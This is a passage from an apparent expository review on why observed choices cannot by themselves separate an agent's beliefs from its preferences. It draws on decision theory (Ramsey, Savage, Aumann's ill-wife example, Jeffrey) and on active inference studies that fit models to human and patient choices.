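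Wei and colleagues write that, without further constraints, their method of estimating rewards and beliefs together also cannot distinguish a truly high reward from a falsely optimistic belief about what an action leads to.

The proof also extends to agents that see only part of the state. One can treat the whole history of actions and observations as the state, since the observer can record it too. Rewards may then depend on everything that has happened so far, which makes the equivalent agents even stranger but does not affect the argument.

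An agent's choices provide far fewer numbers than are needed to work out its preferences and beliefs. In a problem with |S| states and |A| actions, Rawat and Rust count |S|(|A| − 1) independent choice probabilities, and 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns describing the agent's discount factor, rewards and beliefs. A problem the size of the maze, with eight states and four actions, has 24 observed numbers and 281 unknowns. Requiring the believed probabilities to add up to one removes 32 of the unknowns, leaving 249.

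Economists usually resolve most of this ambiguity by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and the researcher can estimate those from what actually happens. Magnac and Thesmar make a version of this assumption so they can concentrate on preferences, but they call it quite strong. They also point out that an agent that always takes the best action never sees what the other actions would have led to, so its own experience cannot correct its beliefs about them. They respond that people's tastes also vary at random, so someone could learn by watching others in the same situation who chose differently. That seems reasonable for a choice many people face, such as when to retire, but less convincing for a patient who has avoided something for years and has never talked to anyone who does it.

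Even with beliefs fixed in this way, the agent's choices don't determine its utilities. Magnac and Thesmar prove that for any discount factor, any distribution of the random tastes and any utilities for one reference action, exactly one set of utilities for the other actions fits the data. The softmax rule is an assumption about the distribution of the random tastes, and a different assumption would give different utilities from the same choices.

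### The complete class theorem

Active inference researchers often cite a related result from statistics, the complete class theorem. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) state in *What is value* that any admissible decision rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. They add that different pairs can lead to the same decisions. Decision theorists know the same problem as the freedom to rescale probabilities and offset the change by rescaling utilities, when those utilities depend on the state.

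Friston and colleagues suggest that active inference resolves this duality, in one sense, by replacing cost functions with prior beliefs. This puts beliefs and preferences into a common mathematical form, but an observer still can't tell which combination an agent has. Ada's and Ben's preferences are both probability distributions over outcomes, and they still make the same choices between the buttons.

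The review *Computational psychiatry* draws a stronger conclusion from the theorem: for any behavior and any reward function, some prior beliefs make the behavior optimal. If "prior beliefs" means beliefs about the state of the world, this is too strong, because the theorem covers only admissible rules. No such belief can justify an action that earns less than another in every possible state. The review acknowledges that the result might seem to allow a Bayesian "just so" story about any choice, but presents it as useful because it means that prior beliefs can fully characterize a patient. They can, but the same patient may have many such characterizations, so finding one that fits is weak evidence that the patient holds those beliefs.

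### When preferences depend only on outcomes

The student in the middle row of the table studied because studying was rewarding in itself. Active inference normally rules out this explanation because C assigns preferences to outcomes, not actions. With this restriction, some world models no longer fit the student's behavior, though a modeler can get around it by treating the effort of studying as an outcome.

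In the planning model, the equivalent restriction is that rewards depend only on the state. All actions available in a state then bring the same immediate reward, which cancels when the agent compares them. Only their expected consequences are left:

ln π(a|s) − ln π(b|s) = δ Σ [ P′(s′|s,a) − P′(s′|s,b) ] V(s′)

A world model P′ fits the behavior if some set of values V, one number for each state, satisfies this equation for every state and every pair of actions. When such a V exists, a suitable reward follows directly:

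R(s) = V(s) − ln Σ exp( δ Σ P′(s′|s,a) V(s′) )

The outer sum runs over actions. The modeler can now adjust only one number per state, instead of one per state-action pair. In a problem the size of the maze, eight values must satisfy 24 equations, so most world models will fail.

For the student, the equation becomes 0.5 = 0.9 × (believed difference in the chance of a good job) × (gap in value between the jobs). If the student thinks studying makes no difference, the right-hand side is zero, so that belief can't satisfy the equation. If the student thinks studying raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.8, the gap must be 1.1. If the student thinks it raises the chance only to 0.4, the gap must be 5.6. The same trade-off separates Ada from Ben.

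The same trade-off exists in any problem of this kind, however many states it has. Given a world model and a set of values that fit the behavior, we can make the agent more skeptical about its own influence by mixing its predictions for every action in a state with one common prediction. If the original predictions keep a weight of k in every state, all the differences between actions shrink by the factor k. Dividing all the values by k then restores the right-hand side of the equation exactly. An agent that doubts its influence can therefore always behave like a more confident one if it cares more about outcomes.

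The restriction does reveal something about *relative* beliefs. Suppose the student could also study in another town, with the same two jobs on offer, and the log odds there were 1.0 instead of 0.5. An observer could conclude that studying seems twice as effective to the student in the other town, without knowing how effective it seems in either.

The restriction to rewards that ignore actions is much more powerful when the observer knows the agent's world model. Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a case with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, where either exactly one such reward explains a given policy or none does. Kang gives a general condition on the world model under which the choices determine rewards over states up to an added constant. Both results depend on knowing the world model, so neither rules out a skeptical agent with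 strong preferences.

Attempts to estimate the discount factor have run into a similar limit. Abbring and Daljord (2020) examined exclusion restrictions, which assume that certain differences between situations or actions do not affect the immediate reward. Some patterns of choice would contradict these restrictions, but the restrictions do not in general narrow the discount factor to a single value, contrary to what many researchers had assumed.

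### When more data help, and when they do not

A fitted preference can be wrong for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy. The model may be unidentified, so that no amount of the same kind of data would determine its parameters. It may be only weakly identified, so that the researcher has too little data to tell similar explanations apart. Or the model may be wrong, in which case the data can yield very precise estimates that are no closer to the truth.

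Priors make non-identifiability easy to miss. Suppose a researcher centers the prior for each of the three factors on Ada's value and uses Schwartenbeck and Friston's shrinkage prior, which has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a logarithmic scale. The subject presses button a 88% of the time, so the product of the three factors is 2 instead of Ada's 1. Even with unlimited data, the best estimate divides the doubling equally among the factors, giving a precision of 1.26, a believed difference of 0.63 and a preference gap of 2.52. The estimate would be the same whether the subject had twice Ada's precision, twice her believed difference or twice her preference gap.

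The usual diagnostics would not look alarming. The standard deviation of each estimate has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.20, and the correlation between any two parameters is −0.5, which many researchers would tolerate. With only two unknown factors, the correlation would be −1 and hard to overlook. A better check is to repeat the fit with the priors centered on Ben's values. If the estimates shift with the priors, the data did not determine them.

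Ben and Cal, facing the two cues, illustrate weak identification. Their choice probabilities, 67% and 80%, are different but close. An observer who considers only these two explanations and starts with even odds needs 60 to 70 choices on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right one. Separating Ada from Ben after the lesson takes about 25 to 40 choices. Someone who recorded only ten choices in each task would learn little, even though the model and tasks are sound. Schwartenbeck and Friston recommend calculating in advance how many trials are needed, and show how the confidence interval for a simulated subject's precision hyperprior depends on the length of the experiment.

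Parameter recovery can fail because the model is unidentified or because the experiment is too short. When Garrido-Pérez and colleagues failed to recover first-stage precision from choices, they could not tell from the low correlation alone which was the cause. Simulating much longer experiments would help settle this. If the estimates converge on the true values, the original problem was a lack of data. If they stop improving while still wrong, the researcher needs to observe another kind of choice or add an assumption.

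More data do not help when the model is wrong. In the maze, a wrongly fixed belief distorted the estimate of precision, and it can distort preferences in the same way. Suppose the true difference between the buttons is 0.5, and a researcher assumes that everyone knows this and has a precision of 1. The preference gap is then the only unknown, and the choices determine it exactly. The estimate is 2 for all three agents, which is correct for Ada but half the true value for Ben. It is also correct for Cal, but only because Cal's higher precision happens to cancel out the weaker belief. The error would appear only if the experimenter changed the true difference to 0.9 and told everyone. The model would then predict that Ben presses button a 86% of the time, but he would press it 97% of the time.

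Rawat and Rust give the same warning about a common practice in economics, assuming that the reward for one action is known in every state. If the assumption is wrong, the model can fit the observed choices perfectly and still give wrong rewards and wrong predictions for a changed environment. In IRL, the riskiest assumption is often the world model. Herman and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, observed that many methods take the world model as known, although an error in it can distort the estimated reward. They knew of no earlier study of how robust these methods are to such errors. They also distinguished cases where the researcher is wrong about the real world from cases where the researcher is right about it but the agent is wrong.

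A poor fit sometimes shows that a model is wrong. Poschl fitted three active inference models to choices from two simulated agents that learned by simple reinforcement. All three fitted badly, with AIC scores above 220, far worse than the profile model's score on its own simulated data. The differences among the three were negligible, so ranking them would not have been useful, but their high scores suggested that all three were wrong. Fit would not reveal the error in Ben's case, because a model with the wrong belief fits Ben's choices exactly as well as the right one.

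## What decision theory assumes in order to separate probability from utility

Decision theorists faced this problem long before active inference. In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey wanted to define the strength of a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. He and his successors found several ways to measure either beliefs or wants while holding the other fixed, but each relies on something that ordinary choices cannot provide.

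### Ramsey's neutral proposition

Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" (1926) starts with a proposition that a person does not care about in itself. Ramsey called a proposition ethically neutral if two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are equally good to that person. For most people, "the next train has an even number" would be an example.

Suppose someone prefers a vacation to a book, but is indifferent between two gambles. One gives the vacation if the number is even and the book if it is odd, and the other does the reverse. If p is the person's degree of belief in "even", and V and B are the utilities of the prizes, indifference means

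pV + (1 − p)B = pB + (1 − p)V

This rearranges to (2p − 1)(V − B) = 0. Since V and B differ, p must be one-half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out that Ramsey's definitions presuppose that the degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation add up to one.

The train number can now serve as a fair coin for measuring utilities. We can set the utility of the vacation at 100 and the book at 0. If the person is indifferent between a bicycle and a gamble that gives the vacation if the number is even and the book if it is odd, the bicycle is worth 50. If they are indifferent between a dinner and the same gamble on the bicycle and the book, the dinner is worth 25. Other outcomes can be measured the same way.

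We can then calculate the remaining probabilities from the utilities. If a person is indifferent between a guaranteed prize with utility a and a gamble that yields utility b if it rains and c if it doesn't, their degree of belief in rain is (a − c)/(b − c). So someone who is indifferent between the dinner and "the vacation if it rains tomorrow, otherwise the book" seems to believe in rain to degree 0.25.

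This last step works only if the vacation is still worth 100 in the rain. If rain halves its value, the same indifference implies a degree of belief of 0.5, because 0.5 × 50 is also 25. Ramsey avoided this mistake by treating each prize as a whole course of the world, so a vacation in the rain has its own utility. But to measure that utility, someone has to offer the rain as part of the prize, so Ramsey imagined an experimenter with the power of the Almighty and a subject who believed in that power.

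Some of Ramsey's followers tried to do without this by calling a proposition neutral whenever the person is indifferent to swapping the prizes. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that this is not enough. Someone who thinks the number has a one-third chance of being even, but would enjoy any prize twice as much if it were, is also indifferent to the swap. To conclude that the probability is one-half, the observer must already know that the person values each prize the same whether the number is even or odd.

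### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) needs no neutral proposition. Savage described an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to every state of the world, and listed postulates about a person's preferences among acts. If the preferences satisfy them, there are probabilities p and utilities u such that the person prefers act f to act g exactly when

Σ p(s) u(f(s)) > Σ p(s) u(g(s))

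(Savage's states are infinite in number, so he used an integral in place of the sum.)

The probabilities come from bets. A person who would rather get a prize if it rains than get the same prize if a particular team wins presumably thinks rain is more likely. To turn such comparisons into numbers, Savage assumed that the states can be divided as finely as necessary, for example by tossing coins. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely results. If the person prefers betting on rain to betting on any 307 of these results, but prefers betting on any 308 of them to betting on rain, their probability of rain is about 0.30.

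Two of the postulates keep the prizes from interfering with the measurement of belief. P3 requires that a person who prefers one consequence to another overall also prefers it given any event that matters to their choices. P4 requires that the size of the prize does not change which event a person would rather bet on. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, argues that P4 is a condition for the measurement to work and not a requirement of rationality, since a sensible person might be more cautious with money in some states than in others.

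The probabilities in Savage's theorem, which textbooks usually describe as unique, are unique only if a given prize has the same utility in every state. Savage's postulates guarantee that the observer *can* describe the person as having such utilities, but not that the description is correct. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls state-independent utility a convention with no implications for choice.

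### Rescaling probabilities and utilities

To see what happens without the convention, let the utility of a consequence x in state s be u(x,s). Pick any positive factor k(s) for each state, multiply the state's probability by it, and divide its utilities by it:

q(s) = k(s) p(s) / K

v(x,s) = u(x,s) / k(s)

Here K is the sum of all the products k(s)p(s), and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The factors cancel within each state, so for every act f

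Σ q(s) v(f(s),s) = (1/K) Σ p(s) u(f(s),s)

The expected utility of every act has been multiplied by the same positive constant, so the ranking of acts is unchanged. Since the factors are arbitrary, q can be any distribution that gives positive probability to the same states.

Consider two people deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

| | Believed chance of rain | Benefit of the umbrella in rain | Cost of carrying it when dry | Net value |
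|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 3 − 1.4 = 1.6 |
| Eli | 0.6 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 − 1.4 = 1.6 |

Dora doubts that it will rain but hates getting wet. Eli expects rain, minds getting wet half as much as Dora does, and finds the umbrella more of a nuisance on a dry day. Multiplying Dora's probabilities by 2 for rain and 4/7 for dry weather gives Eli's, and K is 1 in this example.

Bets on the weather would not help. If a dollar is worth 1 to Dora in any weather, Eli's rescaled utilities make it worth 0.5 to him when it rains and 1.75 when it is dry. A bet that pays a dollar if it rains is then worth 0.3 to each of them, and a bet that pays a dollar if it stays dry is worth 0.7. A bookmaker would conclude that both give rain a 30% chance.

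New evidence need not help either. Suppose both see a dark cloud that they consider twice as likely before rain as before a dry day. Dora's probability rises to 0.46 and Eli's to 0.75, but the same factors still connect the two, so they continue to rank every act alike. This is why Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, could drop P4, represent choices with no probabilities at all, and still allow for Bayesian updating. (If the two follow the softmax rule, the cloud does reveal something, because K is no longer 1. The umbrella's net value is now 3.5 for Dora and 2.9 for Eli, so at a precision of 1 she takes it 97% of the time and he takes it 95%.)

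A forecast that replaces their beliefs lets us tell them apart, as the lesson did with Ada and Ben. If both accept a 30% chance of rain, the umbrella's net value for Eli falls to −0.95, and he leaves it at home.

An agent's choices do not determine which prize has the same value in every state. In "State-Dependent Utilities" (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane imagined acts that pay in either of two currencies, where the states are different exchange rates. Suppose a euro buys one dollar in the first state and two dollars in the second, and someone is indifferent between winning a dollar in one state and winning it in the other. Treating dollars as the constant prize gives each state a probability of one-half. But this person must value a euro in the second state twice as much as a euro in the first, so treating euros as constant gives probabilities of one-third and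 two-thirds. Both descriptions satisfy Savage's postulates and fit every choice, so the probabilities are unique only after someone has decided which prize to treat as constant.

### The man whose wife is ill

The game theorist Robert Aumann put the objection to Savage in a private letter, which Jacques Drèze later printed as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Aumann describes a man whose beloved wife must undergo a dangerous operation. The man thinks she is as likely to survive as a coin is to land heads. If he could win $100 by betting on either her survival or heads, he would still rather bet on her survival, because if he bet on the coin he might win the money but lose his wife, and the money would then mean little to him.

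Baccelli works through four ways a husband might react to losing his wife. In each, a sum x is worth x to him if she lives. If money is worth half as much to him without her, the bet on her survival is worth 50 and the bet on the coin is worth 37.5. An observer using Savage's method would conclude that he puts her chances of survival at two-thirds.

| Husband | Worth of x if she dies | His belief that she will survive | What an observer would infer from his bets |
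|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | Different beliefs, depending on the prize |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | She is certain to survive |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | She will survive with probability 2/3 |

The cautious husband breaks P4. If he can bet on either his wife's death or a one-in-ten event that can happen only if she survives, he chooses the unlikely event when the prize is $100 (an expected utility of 10 against 5) and her death when the prize is $9 (1.5 against 0.9). The ascetic husband breaks P3, since he prefers more money overall but less if she dies. An observer with enough data would notice that something was wrong in both cases, but would not notice a problem with the devastated and downhearted husbands, because their bets satisfy every postulate.

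Savage replied that Aumann had described the consequences too coarsely. The husband's prizes are outcomes like "$100, and my wife is dead" rather than sums of money, and these outcomes can keep the same utility in every state. But Savage's theorem requires preferences among all possible acts, including one that delivers "$100, and my wife is alive" in the state where she has died. Savage admitted to Aumann that this way of talking could sound grotesque, since it would allow him to write that he would not mind being hanged provided it did no damage to his health or reputation. He still thought the language worth adopting so that the theory could cover such dangers.

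Baccelli objects that the redescription also rules out state-dependent utility by definition. Insurance economists find this idea intelligible and routinely assume that the value of money to a person depends on their health.

### What hypothetical choices add

If ordinary choices do not reveal how utility varies between states, an experimenter could ask about hypothetical choices. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) combine a person's actual preferences with those they would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. If the two sets of preferences are consistent in the way the axioms require, they yield both the person's probabilities and their state-dependent utilities.

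In the umbrella example, the observer asks each person to suppose that the chance of rain is some stated number, and finds the number at which they no longer care whether they have an umbrella. Dora's is 1/6, so for her the benefit of an umbrella in rain is five times its inconvenience on a dry day. Eli's is 7/17, so for him the benefit is 1.43 times the inconvenience. The observer already knows from their actual choices among umbrellas, raincoats and bets that, for both of them, the benefit weighted by the probability of rain is 2.14 times the inconvenience weighted by the probability of dry weather. Dividing 2.14 by 5 gives Dora's odds of rain as 3 to 7, and dividing it by 1.43 gives Eli's as 3 to 2.

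This depends on people being able to set their real beliefs aside. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* also shows that the 1983 system does not guarantee unique probabilities, because it uses only one hypothetical distribution, which the theorist picks. An alternative by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee them. The person ranks all lotteries whose prizes combine a state with an outcome, such as "rain, and I have an umbrella". These include lotteries that differ in the chance of rain, so a single set of utilities has to account for all the answers. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalizes this result. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved a similar theorem, using imaginary acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state.

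With this method an observer could recover the beliefs of the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands, but not those of the devastated husband, because no prize matters to him if his wife dies. His hypothetical preferences would at least show that he is indifferent for this reason and not because he considers her death impossible.

The drawback is that some of the comparisons do not correspond to any possible choice. Nobody can choose between "$100, and the operation succeeded" and "$0, and it failed". Baccelli concluded in 2015 that every complete solution must likewise rely on more than choices, at least when the person cannot affect the events in question.

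When people can affect events, their efforts give evidence about which state they prefer. Drèze developed this approach, and Drèze and Rustichini survey it alongside hypothetical preferences. But an archer who stands to win $100 for missing the target may miss on purpose, so his willingness to take the bet reveals little about how good a shot he thinks he is. Savage's method excludes such cases, and *States and Eventualities* argues that the method implicitly assumes that states are independent even of the process of observing preferences. In a 2019 paper, Baccelli revised his earlier view and argued that, under certain assumptions, choices can identify the beliefs of people who do not maximize expected utility, even when those people cannot influence events.

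### Jeffrey's weaker uniqueness

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) treats states, acts and consequences all as propositions. A person ranks propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true, and the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The person ranks "it rains and I have an umbrella" against "it stays dry and I have none", so the theorist cannot freely rescale desirabilities within each state.

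One degree of freedom remains, as the mathematician Ethan Bolker's theorem for this theory shows. Set the desirability of a certain truth to zero, and choose any number c for which 1 + c·des(X) stays positive for every proposition X. Then the pair

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + c·des(X))

des′(X) = des(X) / (1 + c·des(X))

fits the same ranking as P and des. The product of probability and desirability is the same in both pairs, so the averages still work out, and des′ rises whenever des does.

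Suppose good news and bad news are equally likely, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. Setting c to 0.5 raises the probability of good news to 0.75 and lowers its desirability to 0.67, while bad news gets a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of −2. Setting c to −0.5 has the opposite effect and makes bad news more likely. A person's ranking of propositions may therefore not determine even which of two things they consider more probable.

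The ambiguity disappears if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, since any c other than zero would then give some proposition a negative probability. Not everyone believes that outcomes can be good or bad without limit. James Joyce (1999) instead supplemented the ranking with the person's judgments of which propositions are more likely.

### Whether there is a fact to recover

One could hold that Dora and Eli do not really differ. On this view, a probability is part of a representation of someone's choices, and asking which of two equally good representations is true is like asking whether the temperature is really in Celsius. Ramsey moved toward this view in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, which replaced his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability with a reading of it as a condition for consistently maximizing expected utility. Economists who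 only want to predict choices can also work directly with the products of probability and utility, without separating the two.

Others think belief is a real mental state that choices don't fully reveal. The economist Robert Nau treats it as a primitive that people can only report, and Baccelli shows why it matters. Suppose the husband is a surgeon, and his wife wants his professional opinion before she agrees to the operation. He might place the same bets if he believed her chances of survival were one-half and dreaded life without her, or if he believed they were two-thirds and had no such dread, and she has good reason to want to know which is true.

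The second position seems stronger whenever the person might receive new information or give advice. Dora and Eli act alike until they hear a forecast they both trust, and then only one of them carries an umbrella. A defender of the first view can fairly reply that the forecast adds another choice for the representation to fit, but in doing so concedes that the two descriptions were only ever equivalent in what they imply about a limited set of choices, not about people.

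### The same assumption in active inference

Active inference modelers usually adopt Savage's assumption without discussing it. The prior preferences C assign each outcome one log preference, whatever hidden state produced it. Modelers can loosen the assumption as Savage did, by describing outcomes in more detail. The T-maze model already lists a reward in the left arm and a reward in the right arm as separate outcomes, so giving both +4 meant assuming that the subject values them equally.

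Suppose a researcher fixes a person's log preferences at +4 for finding the reward and −4 for missing it, whichever side it is on. The person's actual log preferences are +4 and −4 when the reward is on the left, but only +2 and −2 when it is on the right, and they have no hunch about where it is. If they skip the cue, the left arm has an expected log preference of 1 and the right arm −1 (assuming the correct arm always gives the reward). A researcher who fits only these blind choices will report that the person believes the reward is on the left with probability 0.63. Choices made after reading the cue could expose the error. If the person trusts the cue completely, a hunch would no longer affect their choices, but they would still follow the cue less consistently when it pointed right.

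## What fitted models have found in patients and healthy people

Researchers who fit active inference models to real choices usually assume, as in the T-maze example, that everyone believes the true odds of the task, and then estimate preferences and precision. The results describe what people must want if they hold those beliefs. Whether other beliefs could have produced the same results depends on the task.

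### A taste for variety

In Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, 20 hungry students made 300 choices between pairs of lotteries. Each lottery contained one to four different snacks, and at the end each student received one snack from a lottery they had chosen. Expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer four snacks to one if they are equally good on average. An agent that minimizes risk, in the active inference sense, does have a reason, because its score includes the entropy of the outcomes it expects:

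value of a lottery = average log preference + ln n

Here n is the number of snacks. The researchers fixed the belief that every snack in a lottery was equally likely, which the students knew to be true. They estimated each student's prior precision and log preferences for five snacks relative to a sixth.

The model with the entropy term fit better than the one without it, with a total score of −4,680 against −4,957 (higher is better). In trials where only the entropy term clearly favored one lottery, students chose that lottery 75% of the time. The fitted preferences correlated at 0.90 with the students' own ratings of the snacks, which is good evidence that model inversion can recover what people like when the odds are simple and known.

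The entropy term improved the fit for 15 of the 20 students. One student accounts for about two-thirds of the total difference in scores, although the researchers' group comparison limits the influence of such outliers. For 13 students, at least one estimate lies at the edge of the range the researchers allowed, so a wider range might have given different values.

The fitted precision is also hard to interpret. Precision multiplies the whole value, and the preferences can grow or shrink to compensate, so only the weight the student puts on ln n determines precision. A high estimate therefore means a strong taste for variety, not necessarily consistent choices. The researchers also required precision to be at least 2, so the model always gives at least a 94% chance of choosing four snacks over one that is equally good. The five students whom this model fit worse than expected utility did also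 showed the least taste for variety in a separate regression.

Optimism could also explain the preference for larger lotteries. Suppose a lottery contains one snack with a log preference of 4 and another with −4, and the alternative is a single snack at 0. If a student believes the better snack will come up 59% of the time, that belief adds about as much to the lottery's value as the entropy term does (about 0.69). The students saw no results until the end, so they had no chance to correct such a belief. Optimism is a weaker explanation for a second experiment, in which 19 people chose between sets of colors and saw one of the colors after each choice. They had little to be optimistic about but still preferred larger sets.

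### Avoiding unpleasant pictures

The largest set of phenotyping studies comes from Ryan Smith and colleagues at the Laureate Institute for Brain Research in Tulsa. In their task, a participant moves a figure to one of nine positions on a runway on each of 60 trials. A cloud at one end stands for an unpleasant picture and sound, such as a violent scene or screaming, and a sun stands for a pleasant one. The position nearest an end gives a 90% chance of that end's outcome, and each step away lowers the chance by 10 percentage points. In conflict trials, the cloud also brings 2, 4 or 6 points, and the sun brings none. Other trials offer a cloud without points, or a sun at both ends with 2 points at one of them. The points are not worth money.

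The model has two free parameters. Emotion conflict (EC) is the number of points that would just make up for the unpleasant outcome. Decision uncertainty is roughly the inverse of precision. The researchers fix everything else by assuming that participants believe the stated odds, know that their moves will succeed, and value each point at one unit of log preference.

There is nothing to find out in this task, so only the expected log preference matters. If a position gives the cloud's outcome with probability p, and the cloud brings k points, the position is worth

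p × (k − EC)

The log odds of choosing the position nearest the cloud over the one nearest the sun are then γ × 0.8 × (k − EC). Someone with an EC of 3 should approach the cloud for 4 or 6 points and avoid it for 2.

The first sample had 478 people: 59 healthy participants, 260 with depression or anxiety disorders, and 159 with substance use disorders. Both patient groups chose less consistently than the healthy group and, more surprisingly, tended to avoid the unpleasant pictures less. *Long-term stability of computational parameters during approach-avoidance conflict* (Smith, Kirlic and colleagues, 2021) tested the same people again after a year. *Elevated decision uncertainty and reduced avoidance drives in depression, anxiety and substance use disorders* (Smith, Lavalley and colleagues, 2023) repeated the original study with 480 new people. *Computational Mechanisms of Approach-Avoidance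 Conflict Predictively Differentiate Between Affective and Substance Use Disorders* (Mehta, Hakimi and colleagues, 2025) followed this second sample for a year.

The table gives the results of the two follow-up studies. Reliability is an intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the differences between people had not changed. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. The group comparisons for the first sample use a subset of people matched on age and reading scores.

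| | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| One-year reliability, emotion conflict | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| One-year reliability, decision uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Emotion conflict, healthy above depression/anxiety | d = 0.21 | d = 0.49 |
| Emotion conflict, healthy above substance use | d = 0.63 | d = 1.41 |
| Decision uncertainty, substance use above healthy | d = 0.29 | d = 0.26 (not significant) |

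The d of 1.41 probably overstates how far apart the groups are. It implies a standard deviation of about 0.45 on the researchers' logarithmic scale, but the standard deviation within each group was 0.7 to 0.9. Using that larger spread gives a d of about 0.8, which is still large. The difference came mainly from women. Among men in the second sample, the three groups did not differ significantly in emotion conflict.

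When 30 healthy people repeated the task after two or three weeks, emotion conflict had a test-retest reliability of 0.84, compared with 0.54 for decision uncertainty. The 2023 replication again found higher decision uncertainty in people with substance use disorders, but not in people with depression or anxiety. Both parameters were recovered well in 46 simulations, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.94, but all the simulated participants shared the model's fixed beliefs.

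Decision uncertainty also combines random choice with deliberate hedging. A position's value changes linearly along the runway, so one end is always best unless every position is equally good. Someone who chose the middle every time to hedge would therefore have a best-fitting precision close to zero, as if they had chosen at random. Smith and colleagues suggested in 2021 that patients may tend to stay near the middle instead of committing to one end.

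### Several explanations for one score

Suppose a person finds the unpleasant outcomes as bad as losing 4 points, trusts the stated odds and has a precision of 1. Here is how the fitted values would change if one thing about that person were different.

| Difference | Fitted emotion conflict | Fitted precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| Dislikes the unpleasant outcomes half as much | 2 | 1 |
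| Expects them to be half as bad | 2 | 1 |
| Thinks moving away prevents them half as well as stated | 2 | 1 |
| Cares twice as much about points | 2 | 2 |
| Thinks position has half the stated effect on everything | 4 | 0.5 |

The people in the second, third and fourth rows make the same choices in every type of trial. The patient groups' low scores could therefore reflect milder dislike, or a belief that bad things will happen wherever one stands. The second explanation is somewhat implausible, since the screen presented the pictures and points together and participants saw the outcome of each trial. But fitting the model cannot rule it out, because the model holds this belief fixed.

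Mehta and colleagues offer several explanations of their own. Healthy people may protect their mood because the points are worth so little. Patients may dread missing out on a reward, may already feel too bad for one more unpleasant picture to matter, or may collect points because they think the experimenters want them to. Most of these explanations concern preferences, and the researchers call for a new version of the task that could distinguish between them.

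### Dislike or dread

A therapist would want to know why a particular person has a high score. The person may dislike the unpleasant outcomes more than others do. Or they may expect the outcomes to be worse than they turn out to be, or more likely than the experimenter said.

The task nearly rules out the last explanation, even if participants ignored the stated odds. If someone thinks the unpleasant outcome is 5 percentage points more likely than stated at every position, the extra risk is the same everywhere and doesn't affect where they go. Their beliefs would make them avoid more only if they thought approaching the cloud added more risk than stated. Moving from one end to the other raises the stated chance by 0.8, and the chance they believe in can rise by at most 1, so a true EC of 4 could be fitted as at most 5. The points and the unpleasant outcome come together, so if they also think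 the points are more likely, this effect disappears and only the fitted precision changes.

Stating the odds does not rule out the possibility that some people expect worse pictures than others do. The cloud does not show which picture is coming, and someone who imagines the most disturbing one will avoid it just as someone with a stronger dislike would. Avoidance also gives people fewer chances to learn how bad the pictures are. A person who always moves next to the sun in the 48 trials with a cloud will see about 5 unpleasant pictures, while a person who approaches the cloud in every conflict trial will see about 34.

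The participants' own reports are consistent with either explanation. In the first sample, emotion conflict correlated at 0.75 with how strongly people said they had tried to avoid the pictures, but at only 0.30 with how anxious or uncomfortable the pictures had made them. The figures for the second sample were 0.72 and 0.34. If the score measured only how bad the pictures felt, one might expect a stronger correlation with reported discomfort, though a single question on a seven-point scale is a crude measure.

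The two explanations could call for different treatments. Suppose Fay and Gus both have an EC of 6. Fay expects the pictures to be as bad as losing 6 points, and she is right. Gus expects the same, but would find them only as bad as losing 2. Exposure therapy, which brings people into contact with what they fear, could correct Gus's expectation, after which he should approach the cloud for 4 points. Fay's expectation is already accurate. Repeated viewing might still dull her reaction, but a therapist might do better to address that reaction directly, or to work on how much she values the things she gives up by avoiding.

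Explanations of anxiety match its treatments less neatly in practice. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2023) describes how fear can return after successful exposure therapy, possibly because the person has learned an association with safety that competes with the old fear instead of replacing it. Brown (2023) notes that laboratory studies have not consistently found that anxious people overvalue unpleasant stimuli, and that many exposure techniques do not fit the idea that excessive learned threat causes anxiety.

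Telling participants the odds may also remove the effect of the belief that matters most outside the laboratory. Yamamori and Robinson consider it plausible that anxious people expect bad events to happen more often than good ones. Someone who stays home from parties because they overestimate the chance of being humiliated can't apply that belief on a runway with known odds. Their emotion conflict could be ordinary or even low, which may partly explain why people with anxiety disorders did not avoid more than healthy people in these studies.

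### A sharp goal or a soft one

Participants may also be unsure of their own position in a task, and a model that ignores this uncertainty can attribute its effects to their goals. Cuevas Rivera, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Dependent Risk Aversion*, had 35 people play 48 games of eight choices each between a safe option, with a good chance of a few points, and a risky option, with a smaller chance of more. Players lost all their points from a game if they finished below a threshold, so a sensible player would take more risks when far behind.

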